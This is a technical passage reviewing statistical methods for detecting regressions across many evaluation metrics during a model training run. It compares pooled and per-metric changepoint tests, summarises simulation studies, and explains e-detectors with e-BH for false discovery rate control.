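A developer who doesn't know the date has to search for it, which raises the threshold. The cost is modest because the number of effectively separate splits grows like log T instead of T. *Minimax rates in sparse, high-dimensional changepoint detection* derives the order of magnitude of the smallest detectable total s·μ², where μ is the expected gap at the true changepoint. With L = log log(8T), it is

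√(m·L) if s is at least √(m·L),

and otherwise the larger of s·log(e·m·L/s²) and L.

With a known date, L becomes 1 in the first expression and inside the logarithm, and the separate L term disappears. For 60 checkpoints L is 1.82, which puts the dividing line between sparse and dense at about 13.5 metrics out of 100. (Without the factor of 8, which matters little in long series, it would be about 12.)

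The formula leaves out constant factors, so the ratio between the totals for known and unknown dates is more useful than the totals. Not knowing the date raises the required total from 10 to 13.5 for a dense change and from 10.2 to 12.0 for a change in three metrics. Each metric's shift therefore has to be about 16% larger in the dense case and 8% larger in the sparse one. A much longer run would add little to the required total, since L is only 2.4 even for 6,000 checkpoints.

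A test can reach this rate without trying every split. *Minimax rates in sparse, high-dimensional changepoint detection* compares the first t checkpoints with the last t, for t = 1, 2, 4 and so on up to half the series, so 60 checkpoints require five comparisons. In the running example, the best comparison uses the first and last 16 checkpoints and keeps 77% of the full gap. This is enough for a result about orders of magnitude, but a developer with a short series and thresholds set by shuffling would do better to search every split.

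The developer doesn't need to know s either. The same paper repeats the test for several assumed numbers of changed metrics, which for this battery would be 1, 2, 4, 8 and 100, and still reaches the same rate. *High-dimensional sparsity-adaptive multiple change-point detection* takes a simpler approach. It builds segments of the series by merging neighbours and postpones a merge if either the sum of squares or the largest gap between the two neighbours ranks high.

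Xiang and Gao derive the constants for a penalised Berk-Jones test when the affected metrics all change at the same checkpoint. Their main formula applies when log log T grows like a power of m, which requires extraordinarily long series in the limit. For 100 metrics, 60 checkpoints and three changed metrics, the formula raises the detection limit from 1.55 to 1.69 standard errors. This 9% increase is close to the 8% from the cruder formula.

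A shared changepoint helps a pooled test because the test searches for only one date. Dividing the minimax total by s spreads the extra signal needed for that search over the changed metrics. Again ignoring constants, the separate date term adds about 1.8 to the required μ² if one metric changes, 0.6 if three do and 0.2 if ten do. Xiang and Gao prove that, if the series is not too long, the extra signal needed for the search disappears in the limit as the number of changed metrics grows.

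Per-metric tests can't share the penalty for searching over dates, because each test searches for its own date. With m metrics and T checkpoints, the search raises the largest gap among the unchanged metrics from about √(2 log m) to about √(2 log m + 2 log log T), however many metrics have changed. For 100 metrics and 60 checkpoints, that is a rise from 3.0 to 3.5. When only one metric has changed, the pooled test loses its advantage, and Xiang and Gao prove that no test has a lower detection limit than this. The advantage also shrinks when regressions start at different checkpoints.

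### Naming the changed metrics takes larger shifts

An alarm can be much more reliable than the list of metrics that comes with it. When three metrics shift by 3, Bonferroni raises an alarm 69% of the time but flags each regressed metric only 32% of the time. When twenty metrics shift by 1.5, the sum of squares raises an alarm in 86% of runs, while Bonferroni flags an average of only half a metric out of the twenty.

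To list the shifted metrics accurately, a method has to distinguish them from unchanged metrics that also have large gaps. About m^(1−r) unchanged metrics have gaps above μ, and so do half of the m^(1−β) shifted ones. If r < β, most of the metrics above μ are therefore unchanged. Jin and Ke prove that in that case no method makes substantially fewer mistakes than listing nothing. If r > β, a simple cutoff on the gaps can find most of the shifted metrics. Finding all of them with no false entries requires r > (1 + √(1 − β))².

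For 100 metrics, these three limits correspond to the following values of μ:

| Shifted metrics | Detecting that some changed | Naming most of them | Naming all with no errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.03 | 3.03 | 3.03 |
| 3 | 1.55 | 2.65 | 4.52 |
| 5 | 1.18 | 2.45 | 4.83 |
| 7 | 0.84 | 2.31 | 5.01 |

With one shifted metric, the limits are the same, because a gap large enough to trigger the alarm also identifies the metric. As more metrics shift, detection becomes easier because the evidence adds up, but a perfect list becomes harder because even the weakest shifted gap has to exceed the strongest unchanged one. In the running example, the gaps of 1.8 at checkpoint 42 fall between the limits for detecting and naming. The final gaps of 4.5 are almost exactly at the limit for a perfect list.

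Arias-Castro and colleagues point out that, between the first two limits, most of the smallest p-values may belong to unchanged metrics. In some cases no list could have a false discovery rate below 100%, yet higher criticism still detects the change with near certainty. Loosening the threshold for the list would not help there, since it would mostly add false entries.

The share of missed metrics falls gradually around the naming limit, also written μ = √(2 log(m/s)). In *Sharp multiple testing boundary for sparse sequences*, Abraham, Castillo and Roquain (2021) measure a procedure's error as its false discovery rate plus the expected share of shifted metrics it misses. If every shift equals the naming limit plus a constant b, the smallest achievable error tends to 1 − Φ(b), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. Nearly all of this error comes from missed metrics, so the best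 list misses half of the shifted metrics at the limit, 16% at one standard error above it and 2% at two.

BH reaches this optimum if its level α falls slowly as the battery grows. A typical choice in the paper is of order 1/√(log m). Taken literally, that would be 0.47 for 100 metrics, which almost no developer would accept. At the usual 5% level, BH needs larger shifts than the theory implies. It would miss about 35% of three metrics that shift by 3.65, one standard error above the limit, instead of 16%. It would need shifts of about 3.7 to name 80% of ten shifted metrics, whereas the sum of squares has an 80% chance of raising an alarm when the shifts are 2.0.

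A different rule for building the list is unlikely to close this gap. *Sharp Asymptotic Minimaxity of the Gavrilov–Benjamini–Sarkar Step-Down Testing Procedure* (Ghosh, 2026) studies a rule that starts with the smallest p-value and stops at the first one that misses its threshold. Ghosh proves that this rule reaches the same limit of 1 − Φ(b), again with a slowly falling level, even though BH does not stop at the first miss.

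During a run, detecting a regression can take fewer checkpoints than naming the metrics that regressed. Gong, Kipnis and Xie (2024), in *Higher-criticism for sparse multi-stream change-point detection*, apply higher criticism to running per-metric tests and show that the detection delay tends to ρ*(β)/r checkpoints, rounded up, where r now measures the shift at a single checkpoint. No alarm based on the same per-metric statistics can be faster in the limit. In the running example, a regressed metric shifts by about 1.3 standard errors per checkpoint relative to a known baseline. The formula gives a delay of two checkpoints for detecting a change, and the same reasoning gives five for naming most of the changed metrics. Real delays would be longer, partly because the theorem assumes a monitoring period much shorter than log m, which is only 4.6 for 100 metrics.

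## Simulated comparisons of the two approaches

Simulations can compare the two approaches without assuming normal data or a known change date, but the results cover only the settings simulated. The two most direct comparisons reach opposite conclusions. De and Mukherjee find that testing each series separately detects rare changes far more often than a pooled test. Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2026), in *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection*, find that pooled tests usually raise an alarm sooner.

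### Exact tests against a Euclidean norm

De and Mukherjee simulate independent series of yes-or-no observations, like a battery with one prompt per metric. In runs with a change, some of the series change their rate at the same point. The local alarm runs an exact test on every series and applies BH at the 10% level. The global alarm uses the Euclidean CUSUM with δ = 1/2 or δ = 1 and sets its threshold by shuffling the columns 1,000 times. When no series changed, both kinds of alarm went off in 8% to 12% of runs, so the comparison is fair with respect to false alarms.

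In one setting, 200 series had 200 observations each, and in ten of them the rate rose from 1% to 10% halfway through. The two global tests detected a change in 23% and 32% of runs, while the BH-based tests did so in 73% to 85%. But on average the BH-based tests flagged only 19% to 29% of the changed series. Their average share of false flags was 9% to 10%, just within the limit. Adaptive versions of BH raised the detection rate by at most two percentage points.

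The table gives results for this and other settings. The last two columns show the range over three exact tests.

| Series and length | Rate and timing of change | Changed series | Global, δ = 1/2 | Global, δ = 1 | BH-based alarm | Changed series flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 of length 200 | 1% to 10% after 100 | 10 | 23% | 32% | 73–85% | 19–29% |
| 200 of length 200 | 1% to 10% after 100 | 30 | 79% | 93% | 100% | 37–52% |
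| 200 of length 200 | 1% to 10% after 175 | 10 | 15% | 12% | 61–72% | 10–14% |
| 1,000 of length 50 | 1% to 30% after 25 | 10 | 26% | 40% | 36–43% | 5–7% |
| 1,000 of length 50 | 1% to 30% after 25 | 20 | 57% | 79% | 59–72% | 7–10% |
| 1,000 of length 50 | 1% to 30% after 25 | 30 | 85% | 97% | 74–82% | 8–12% |
| 1,000 of length 50 | 1% to 30% after 40 | 20 | 42% | 17% | 75–86% | 12–15% |
| 1,000 of length 50 | 1% to 30% after 40 | 30 | 67% | 24% | 89–94% | 14–17% |

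Global testing detects changes more often when many short series change in the middle. With 10 changed series out of 1,000, the two approaches performed nearly equally well. With 20, the better global test detected the change in 79% of runs and the best BH-based test in 72%. With 30, the figures were 97% and 82%. These results fit the earlier calculation, which found that the two approaches perform equally well at about 15 changed metrics out of 1,000.

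Short series also limit how small the p-value from a single exact test can be. A changed series has 25 observations after the change, at a rate of 30%, so it typically contains seven or eight ones. Even if all of them fall in the second half, the p-value at the correct split is only between 0.004 and 0.01. The first BH threshold for 1,000 series is 0.0001, which most changed series can't reach on their own, but the global test can add up their shifts.

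The result reverses when the change comes late. With 20 changed series and a change after observation 40, the global tests fell to 42% and 17%, while the BH-based tests rose to between 75% and 86%. The exact tests work well here because a few 1s clustered near the end are also strong evidence. Three 1s, all in the last ten observations, have a p-value of 0.006, about the same as seven or eight 1s, all in the second half. The global test with δ = 1 fell the most because it gives little weight to splits near the end. The late change is the more relevant case for a developer who wants to catch a recent regression.

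### Reasons for caution about the gap

The reported power of the global tests is surprisingly low. In the first setting, the table should contain about 200 ones in the first half and 290 in the second, and the difference between two such totals typically varies by about 22 by chance. If the date of the change were known, comparing the totals would therefore detect it in about 99% of runs. The Euclidean norm should be more sensitive. At the true changepoint, its square should average about 2.7 times its typical value after shuffling, and the shuffled values vary by only about 13%.

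Searching over all dates reduces power somewhat, but with δ = 1 it shouldn't lower the detection rate to 32%. By a similar calculation, detection should be almost certain for 20 changed series out of 1,000 at length 50, but the reported rate is 79%. The simulation may differ from its description. If the global test works as defined, it could outperform local testing in some of the mid-series comparisons where the published tables show local testing ahead. The simulation is small enough for a developer to rerun before relying on the size of the gap.

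The theory also gives reason to doubt that a sum of squares would fall 50 points behind the per-series tests. For 200 metrics, the break-even point calculated earlier is about seven changed metrics, so with ten changed series the sum of squares should do about as well as the per-series tests or slightly better.

### Several changes and count data

De and Mukherjee also simulated 200 series in which two changed three times, resembling a regression that arrives in steps or partly recovers. When the rate in those two series rose steadily from 1% to 30%, the best BH-based test detected a change in 95% of runs and the better global test in 33%. When the rate went from 1% to 20%, back to 10% and then up to 30%, BH detected a change in 81% of runs with the likelihood ratio test but in 48% with the CUSUM test. The better global test detected a change in 19%.

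Simulations with Poisson counts gave broadly similar results. In one setting with 1,000 series of length ten, the average count in two of the series rose from 0.3 to 3.5 halfway through. The BH-based tests detected this in 60% to 63% of runs, and the global tests in 21% and 38%. These results are all multiples of 1%, which suggests about 100 runs instead of the stated 1,000. If so, chance alone could move each result by about five percentage points.

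### Senate votes and phone calls

In the same study, De and Mukherjee applied the local tests to two real datasets and found details that a single alarm would have missed. The first dataset covers 50 US Senate votes between August 1994 and January 1995. Each pair of the 100 seats has a series showing whether the two voted alike. After dropping pairs that almost always or almost never agreed, they tested 4,328 pairs with BH at the 5% level and flagged between 1,950 and 1,987.

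The estimated dates cluster around 1 December 1994, where the global method also placed its changepoint. The list of flagged pairs adds detail about which relationships changed. For example, one Arkansas seat stopped voting with two Arizona seats, while the tests found no change between the other Arkansas seat and those two. The change was dense, with nearly half of the pairs flagged, so it isn't surprising that the global method also found it. The number of flags overstates how much separate evidence there is, because one senator who changes sides can alter up to 99 pairs.

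The second dataset records phone calls among 90 people at MIT over 48 weeks. Most pairs rarely called each other, which left 60 pairs to test, and BH flagged 39 to 45 of them. The flagged pairs' estimated changepoints cluster around week 20, just before winter break, and week 33, just before spring break. An earlier global analysis found one changepoint at week 24, between the two clusters. In a training run, a similar error could lead developers to inspect data from a period when nothing had gone wrong.

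### Detection delay at equal average time to false alarm

Dandapanthula and Ramdas compare alarms raised during monitoring rather than after it. They simulate 50 independent streams of normally distributed data, 5 or 25 of which shift upwards from observation 101. They set each method's threshold so that a false alarm takes about 1,000 observations on average. They then measure the delay between the change and the alarm over 2,000 runs, excluding runs in which a false alarm came first.

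Their own methods, e-d-BH and e-d-Bonferroni, compare a running measure of the evidence in each stream with a BH-type threshold and a fixed threshold, respectively. The three pooled methods combine evidence across streams. Sum-CUSUM adds up the streams' running CUSUMs. Xie and Siegmund's mixture, here with p₀ = 0.1, reduces the influence of small gaps. Chan's method transforms each CUSUM so that weak evidence counts for less, then adds up the results. The table gives average delays in numbers of observations and shifts in standard deviations of a single observation.

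| Method | 5 streams shift by 0.4 | 25 streams shift by 0.4 | 5 streams shift by 0.75 | 25 streams shift by 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-d-BH | 43.6 | 26.8 | 15.6 | 10.2 |
| e-d-Bonferroni, best version | 44.0 | 27.5 | 15.7 | 10.4 |
| Sum-CUSUM | 37.2 | 8.0 | 13.3 | 3.0 |
| Xie-Siegmund mixture | 33.9 | 9.1 | 11.1 | 3.4 |
| Chan | 43.7 | 8.8 | 11.1 | 3.6 |

When half of the streams change, the pooled methods take about a third as long as the per-stream ones. With five changed streams, their advantage is much smaller. For shifts of 0.4, the mixture is about ten observations faster than e-d-BH, but Chan's method, which assumes a shift of 1, is no faster. The mixture does well even though it has to estimate the size of the shifts, which the per-stream rules and Sum-CUSUM are given in advance.

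Like the Simes alarm, BH raises its first alarm hardly any sooner than Bonferroni. Its advantage is that it identifies more of the changed streams, which this experiment doesn't measure.

Methods with the same average time to a false alarm can differ in how often they raise one early in the run. In the simulations with 25 shifts of 0.4, e-d-BH raised a false alarm before observation 101 in 2.6% of runs, Sum-CUSUM in 3.3%, and the mixture and Chan's method each in about 9.2%. A running CUSUM starts at zero and takes time to build up to its threshold, so its false alarms tend to come later.

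A developer whose run lasts about 100 checkpoints cares about false alarms within that span. Matching the methods on that risk would lower e-d-BH's threshold and shorten its delay, so the table probably overstates the mixture's lead for such a run. The comparison between e-d-BH and Sum-CUSUM is fairer because their early false alarm rates are similar. Sum-CUSUM was still about six observations faster with five shifts of 0.4, and about 19 faster with 25 such shifts.

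### Why the conclusions differ

The more important difference between the two studies is their choice of competing method. Unlike the Euclidean norm, the mixture suppresses most of the noise from unchanged series, and Sum-CUSUM limits it by resetting a series' evidence to zero whenever that series looks unchanged. The number of changed series doesn't explain the disagreement, because five out of 50 and ten out of 200 are both slightly above the break-even point for a sum of squares, so neither study's main setting is very sparse by that measure.

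Xie and Siegmund show in a single simulation how the choice of rival method affects the comparison. They monitor 100 streams with an average of about 5,000 observations between false alarms, or roughly one false alarm in 83 healthy runs of 60 checkpoints. The delays below are for shifts of 1.3 standard deviations, about the size of the regressions in the running example. The first method raises an alarm when the evidence in any one stream is strong enough, so it represents per-metric testing.

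| Changed streams out of 100 | Largest single stream | Mixture, p₀ = 0.1 | Sum of squares, p₀ = 1 | Sum-CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.3 | 20.3 | 32.9 | 38.1 |
| 3 | 11.6 | 9.3 | 12.6 | 16.4 |
| 5 | 9.7 | 6.9 | 7.9 | 11.4 |
| 10 | 8.4 | 4.6 | 4.7 | 7.4 |
| 30 | 6.6 | 2.7 | 2.4 | 4.0 |

With three changed streams, as in the running example, the per-stream alarm is faster than the sum of squares and Sum-CUSUM but slower than the mixture. Whether local or global testing looks better therefore depends on which global methods a study includes. The mixture is faster by 2.3 checkpoints, a delay that a developer might gladly accept for an alarm that also identifies a metric. With only one changed stream, the per-stream alarm is faster than every pooled method in the table, but Dandapanthula and Ramdas did not simulate a change that sparse.

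Running two mixtures in parallel can reduce a single mixture's weakness in very sparse cases. In a separate simulation with 400 streams, Xie and Siegmund compared a single mixture with p₀ = 0.1 to a pair with p₀ = 0.02 and 0.33. When one stream shifted by 1.5, the pair cut the delay from 23.3 to 17.8 observations. When 160 streams shifted by 0.2, the delay fell from 14.4 to 12.3.

*Sequential detection of a temporary change in multivariate time series* (Watson, Septier and colleagues, 2021) shows the same crossover in simulations of a smaller set of ten sensors. With the methods matched at 30,000 observations between false alarms, an alarm based on the largest CUSUM was faster when one or two sensors changed, and an alarm based on the sum was faster when three or more did. Summing the CUSUMs after leaving out sensors with weak evidence was a good compromise.

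The studies also test the methods on different problems. De and Mukherjee's tests must estimate each series' original rate from the short table being tested, while the monitoring simulations supply the healthy mean and noise level in advance. Performance is also measured differently, as power on a complete table or as detection delay during monitoring. The monitoring rules keep collecting data until they detect the change, so a method that would miss it in a short table may still detect it later.

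### Pooled tests across levels of sparsity

Halme and Koivunen (2026), in *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection*, compared six pooled methods on 100 streams, of which 1, 25, 50 or 100 changed. They kept the total signal constant, so a single changed stream shifted by one standard deviation, while 100 changed streams shifted by about 0.1 standard deviations each. Differences in delay therefore come from how well each method suits the number of changed streams, rather than from stronger evidence when more streams change. They set every method to give about 1,000 observations between false alarms.

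When only one stream changed, the fastest methods were Xie and Siegmund's mixture, Chan's method and OCD, which applies several cutoffs in parallel and ignores evidence below each. Their advantage shrank as more streams changed. A CUSUM that estimates the shifts from recent data and shrinks the estimates to reduce noise became increasingly competitive when many streams changed. The classic likelihood ratio method, which corresponds to the mixture with p₀ = 1, performed about equally well at every level of sparsity, but a more specialised method could beat it by a wide margin when very few or very many streams changed.

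This comparison can help a developer choose among pooled tests, but it can't show whether to pool, because none of the six methods tests streams separately. It also has no results for between 1 and 25 changed streams, the range where the ranking of per-stream and pooled alarms reverses in the other simulations.

The performance of offline tests also depends on how many series change. Yan and colleagues compared their combined tests with four adaptive alternatives on 200 series of length 200, with between 1 and 180 changed series. No method was best in every setting. Some alternatives did better when very few series changed, while the combined tests lost less power when an intermediate number changed. A developer who can't predict the number of regressions may prefer the combined tests' steadier performance to the best result at one extreme.

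### Correlation, drift and changing prompts

The simulations by De and Mukherjee and by Halme and Koivunen use independent streams, as does Dandapanthula and Ramdas's comparison of alarms, but the metrics of one model usually share noise. Halme and Koivunen note that whitening can often remove the correlation, but it requires an accurate covariance matrix, and 60 checkpoints are too few to estimate one for 100 metrics. Dandapanthula and Ramdas do simulate correlated streams elsewhere in their paper, but only to test how well methods identify the changed streams, and they don't include the pooled methods in that test.

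Correlation over time has received somewhat more attention. *Adaptive Change Point Inference for High Dimensional Time Series with Temporal Dependence* compares tests based on the largest shift, which act like a per-metric alarm, with tests based on the sum. The largest-shift tests had much higher power for sparse changes and the sum-based tests did better for dense ones, so the usual ranking held despite the correlation. The power comparison omits two existing methods because their false alarm rates were too far from the nominal level. For a training run with correlated checkpoints, setting the threshold correctly may matter more than choosing between a sum and a maximum.

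None of the main comparisons includes gradual drift in healthy series. Drift would probably trigger more false alarms from a pooled test than from a per-metric alarm, because the pooled test adds up small movements across many metrics, while the per-metric alarm reacts mainly to large movements in single metrics.

The simulations also leave out changes to the measurement itself, such as replaced prompts or a new judge. A pooled test would detect the resulting jump quickly but would not show its source. If per-metric testing suddenly flagged half the battery, the developer would have a reason to check the prompts and the judge before concluding that the model had regressed.

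## Testing at every checkpoint while training continues

A test designed to be run once raises too many false alarms when the developer repeats it after every checkpoint and acts on the first alarm.

Dandapanthula and Ramdas measured this effect by simulating 100 independent streams over 400 time points with no changes. They used a method from *Non-Restarting CUSUM charts and Control of the False Discovery Rate* (Gandy and Lau, 2012), which runs a CUSUM on each stream, converts its current value into a p-value and applies BH at 5% at each time point. The chance of flagging at least one stream was close to the intended 5% at individual time points: 5.1% at time 100, 5.4% at time 200 and 4.7% at time 400. But in 90.6% of runs the method flagged at least one stream at some point, so a developer who stops at the first alarm would have stopped all of those runs because of a false alarm.

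Neighbouring looks share most of their data, so the 400 looks produced only as many false alarms as about 46 independent looks would. The running example has only 60 looks, but each checkpoint provides about six times as much evidence about a regression as one observation in the simulation, so repeated 5% tests would probably stop most healthy runs there too.

A Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of looks, is safe but too strict. In the simulation, it cut the share of runs with a false alarm to 0.4%.

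### Average run length

Online monitors usually limit false alarms through the average run length (ARL), the average time to the first alarm if nothing ever changes. Dandapanthula and Ramdas prove that any procedure with a finite ARL has a worst-case false discovery rate of one.

If the ARL is finite, the first alarm must eventually occur even when nothing ever changes, because any chance of waiting forever would make the average infinite. Every entry on the list at that alarm is false, so a developer who reports the list then has an FDR and an FWER of 100%. Raising the ARL to 10,000 observations delays the false report but leaves both rates at 100%.

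This result concerns monitoring without a fixed end, but a training run ends, and a healthy one can finish before its first alarm. The developer therefore needs a limit on the chance of a false alarm during the run, which the ARL alone does not provide. For example, a test with an ARL of 1,200 checkpoints could still raise a false alarm at checkpoint 1 in half of all healthy runs, if its first alarm came at checkpoint 2,399 in the other half.

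### Error over patience

Dandapanthula and Ramdas propose a measure that lets the permitted error grow with the time spent monitoring. They call it error over patience (EOP):

EOP = largest value of (FDR when monitoring stops) / (expected number of checkpoints until it stops)

The error over patience (EOP) is the largest ratio of the FDR to the expected stopping time, over all possible changepoints and all stopping rules that use only the data seen so far. If the EOP is at most α, the FDR is at most α times the expected stopping time.

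In the running example, the developer can divide an error budget of 5% by 60 checkpoints, which gives α = 1/1,200. A rule that stops at checkpoint 12 on average then has an FDR of at most 1%, and any rule that stops by the end of the run has an FDR of at most 5%. The same limit implies an ARL of at least 1,200 checkpoints, the length of 20 complete runs.

It also limits false alarms when some metrics really have regressed. Suppose the developer acts only when five metrics are flagged, and no more than two ever regress. At least three of the five flags must then be false, so the average wait for such an alarm is at least 3/5 × 1,200, or 720 checkpoints.

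### Building up evidence for one metric

To keep the EOP below α, the developer tracks the evidence for a change in each metric. The starting point is an evidence factor, which compares how well two rates explain the latest count. For x unsafe responses out of 200, a baseline rate p₀ and a regressed rate p₁, the factor is

L = (p₁/p₀)^x × ((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀))^(200 − x)

With rates of 5% and 7%, a count of 10 gives a factor of 0.51 and a count of 14 gives 2.12. If the true rate is still 5%, the factor averages exactly 1.

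Multiplying the factors from checkpoint j onwards measures the evidence for a change that started at j. Since j is unknown, the developer has to combine all possible starting points. The Shiryaev-Roberts statistic adds up the products, and the CUSUM keeps the largest. Both start at zero and need only a simple update at each checkpoint:

Shiryaev-Roberts: M_t = (M_(t−1) + 1) × L_t

CUSUM: M_t = max(M_(t−1), 1) × L_t

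The CUSUMs in earlier sections add up deviations, while this one multiplies factors, which amounts to adding their logarithms. Here is how both statistics respond to an invented series of counts:

| Checkpoint | Unsafe responses | Factor | Shiryaev-Roberts | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 8 | 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 13 | 1.48 | 2.12 | 1.48 |
| 4 | 17 | 6.21 | 19.4 | 9.2 |
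| 5 | 15 | 3.04 | 61.9 | 28.0 |
| 6 | 16 | 4.34 | 273 | 122 |

Both statistics start a new product at every checkpoint, so the good result at checkpoint 2 hardly slows the later rise, and a long healthy period doesn't hide a late regression.

The Shiryaev-Roberts and CUSUM statistics are both e-detectors, a concept from *E-detectors* (2022). An e-detector is a running measure of evidence that starts at zero and is never negative. If the metric never changes, the e-detector's expected value when monitoring stops is at most the expected number of checkpoints elapsed, whatever the stopping rule. The Shiryaev-Roberts statistic meets this condition because, without a change, its expected value after t checkpoints is t. The CUSUM also meets it because it is never larger than the Shiryaev-Roberts statistic.

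Ramdas (2026) shows in *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control* that an unchanged metric's e-detector reaches a threshold b within t checkpoints with probability at most t/b. With b = 1,200, the probability of a false alarm is at most 5% over a run of 60 checkpoints. Ramdas also proves that any alarm that satisfies this kind of limit for every stopping rule is equivalent to an e-detector with a threshold. The limit can count scored checkpoints instead of elapsed ones. Scoring a resource-intensive metric at every third checkpoint therefore reduces the limit on its false alarm probability to a third, provided the decision to skip a checkpoint doesn't depend on its result.

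### From evidence to a list

An e-value is a nonnegative measure of evidence whose average is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. *False discovery rate control with e-values* (Wang and Ramdas, 2020) adapts BH to e-values. The adapted procedure, e-BH, sorts the m e-values from largest to smallest and finds the largest rank r whose e-value is at least m/(αr). It then flags the top r hypotheses. The e-d-BH method from the earlier simulations applies this rule to e-detectors at every checkpoint.

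In the running example, the threshold for the r-th largest e-detector is 100 × 1,200/r, or 120,000/r. The first three thresholds are therefore 120,000, 60,000 and 40,000. Suppose the three largest e-detectors are 90,000, 65,000 and 41,000. The largest is below its threshold, but the third is above 40,000, so e-d-BH flags all three metrics. e-d-Bonferroni requires at least 120,000 for every metric, so it flags none.

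The FDR limit follows from a short calculation. If the list has N metrics when monitoring stops, each has evidence of at least m/(αN), so its 1/N share of the list is at most α/m times its evidence. Summing over the unchanged metrics shows that the false share of the list is at most α/m times their total evidence. There are at most m unchanged metrics, and the expected evidence of each is at most the expected stopping time, so the FDR is at most α times the expected stopping time. *A General Stability Approach to False Discovery Rate Control* (2025) presents the same argument for e-BH.

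This argument allows the metrics to be dependent, but it requires each factor to average at most 1 given all earlier results from all metrics. That can fail if one metric's results give advance information about another's, for example if two metrics judge the same responses and the developer sees one metric's scores a day before the other's.

### How long detection takes in the running example

At a rate of 7%, the average log factor is 0.753, so the evidence typically doubles at each checkpoint. A product that starts at the changepoint takes about 15.5 checkpoints to reach 120,000, or 14 to reach the threshold of 40,000 that applies if all three regressed metrics qualify together. The regression after checkpoint 40 would therefore typically go unflagged until about checkpoint 55. A regression to 10% would take about four checkpoints to flag.

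By the end of the run, a regressed metric's product exceeds 120,000 about 72% of the time. The Shiryaev-Roberts statistic does somewhat better because it adds the products from other starting points. The offline Bonferroni test in the earlier calculation, which was run only once and with the date of the change given, detected a regressed metric about 89% of the time.

No other procedure with the same EOP limit can be much faster when false alarms are very rare, because strong evidence about other metrics can't prove that a particular metric changed. For independent normal streams, Dandapanthula and Ramdas prove that the shortest possible worst-case delay approaches 2 log(1/α)/μ² observations as α shrinks, where μ is the size of the shift, measured in standard deviations. Both e-d-BH and e-d-Bonferroni achieve this delay. For the running example, the formula gives 9.4 checkpoints, but it doesn't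 include the number of metrics. Correcting for 100 metrics adds about six checkpoints.

Assuming the wrong regressed rate slows detection but doesn't raise the false alarm rate. *Sequential change-point detection* (2022) describes averaging several e-detectors, each designed for a different rate after the change. The average is also an e-detector. With three candidate rates, it is always at least a third as large as the largest of the three, so averaging delays detection by at most about 1.5 checkpoints in this example.

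A wrong baseline is much more serious. If a healthy metric's rate is 5.5% instead of the assumed 5%, its factor averages 1.52 instead of 1, and the limit on false alarms no longer holds. If the developer used 5.5% as the baseline to allow for harmless drift, a real regression to 7% would need about 29 checkpoints to reach 120,000. The run has only 20 left, so the test could miss the regression altogether.

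Reusing the same prompts at every checkpoint is safe in this respect because it lowers the variance of the counts, which reduces the average factor. Drift and correlation between checkpoints can raise that factor.

### First reports and complete lists

The first alarm usually comes with a very incomplete list. Dandapanthula and Ramdas simulated 100 independent normal streams, 50 of which shifted by half a standard deviation, and recorded the first non-empty list within 400 observations. They tested the methods above and two Bayesian rules, a BH-type rule by Chen, Zhang and Poor and a rule from *Optimal Parallel Sequential Change Detection under Generalized Performance Measures* (Lu, Chen and Li, 2022). The table's last four columns describe the first list when the change came at observation 101 or 251.

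| Method | False report when nothing changes | FDR, change at 101 | Changed streams named | FDR, change at 251 | Changed streams named |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-d-BH | 2.7% | 0.3% | 2.05 | 2.1% | 1.98 |
| e-d-Bonferroni | 2.7% | 0.3% | 1.07 | 2.0% | 1.06 |
| Gandy and Lau, 5% at each time | 90.6% | 62.0% | 1.18 | 81.6% | 0.61 |
| Gandy and Lau, 5% divided by 400 | 0.4% | 0.5% | 1.75 | 0.5% | 1.82 |
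| Chen, Zhang and Poor | 2.9% | 0.9% | 2.01 | 2.5% | 1.84 |
| Lu and colleagues | 94.9% | 69.5% | 0.40 | 91.9% | 0.10 |

Among the methods that limited errors at the first report, e-d-BH flagged more of the changed streams than the others, but only two out of 50. Its first report came about 29 observations after the change, compared with 38 to 39 for the time-adjusted Gandy-Lau method. When only ten streams changed at observation 101, e-d-BH took 41 observations to report and flagged 1.4 of the ten streams on average.

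Most of the list takes much longer to appear. In a second set of runs, Dandapanthula and Ramdas kept monitoring after the first alarm and measured how long each method took to have 80% of the changed streams on its list at once. (SHEREF, in the last row, is described below.)

| Method | Any alarm within 400 observations when nothing changes | Time to name 80% of 10 changed streams | Time to name 80% of 50 |
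|---|---|---|---|
| e-d-BH | 3.1% | 84.7 | 76.9 |
| e-d-Bonferroni | 3.1% | 103.8 | 112.0 |
| Separate alarms, no correction for 100 streams | 97.0% | 61.3 | 67.9 |
| SHEREF | 5.9% | 77.1 | 68.3 |

With ten changed streams, e-d-BH therefore took about twice as long to identify 80% of them as to raise its first alarm. Its falling threshold made it faster than e-d-Bonferroni and also helps when regressions start at different times. In another simulation, ten streams changed at time 101 and ten more at time 201. By time 201, the first group could lower the threshold for the second from 800,000 to 80,000. The FDR stayed well below 5%, even with a correlation of 0.5 between streams.

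There may be room to shorten these delays by lowering the thresholds further. *Boosting e-BH via conditional calibration* (2024) notes that the FDR of e-BH is often far below its target, which reduces power. But in this simulation the false alarm rate of 3.1% is already fairly close to 5%, so the gain would be modest.

### Control at a date fixed in advance

Some reviews happen on a fixed schedule, for example at checkpoints 20, 40 and 60, regardless of the data. If the developer acts on only one of them, chosen in advance, FDR control at each fixed checkpoint is enough. Gandy and Lau's original method provides this for independent streams whose distribution before the change is known.

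*Sequential Change Point Detection with FDR Control in Reconfigurable Sensor Networks* (Lee, Chen and Li, 2025) removes the independence requirement. Its method, SHEREF, divides the Shiryaev-Roberts statistic by t to get an e-value at checkpoint t, then applies e-BH. In the running example, the threshold is 2,000t/r. At checkpoint 42 that is 84,000/r, compared with 120,000/r for e-d-BH, so SHEREF detects a regression about half a checkpoint sooner. At checkpoint 10, it would detect one 2.4 checkpoints sooner.

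SHEREF's FDR limit does not hold for a developer who stops at the first alarm. In a simulation by Dandapanthula and Ramdas, a healthy run had a 0.15% chance of producing a non-empty list at time 400 and a 5.9% chance of producing one at some point. Because 5.9% is only slightly above 5%, using SHEREF as an alarm did little harm in that simulation, but no theorem guarantees the same result in other settings.

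Lee and colleagues also allow streams to enter and leave. A developer could therefore retire a prompt set that has leaked into the training data and replace it with a new one, as long as the decision doesn't depend on future results. The threshold then depends on the largest number of metrics ever active at once.

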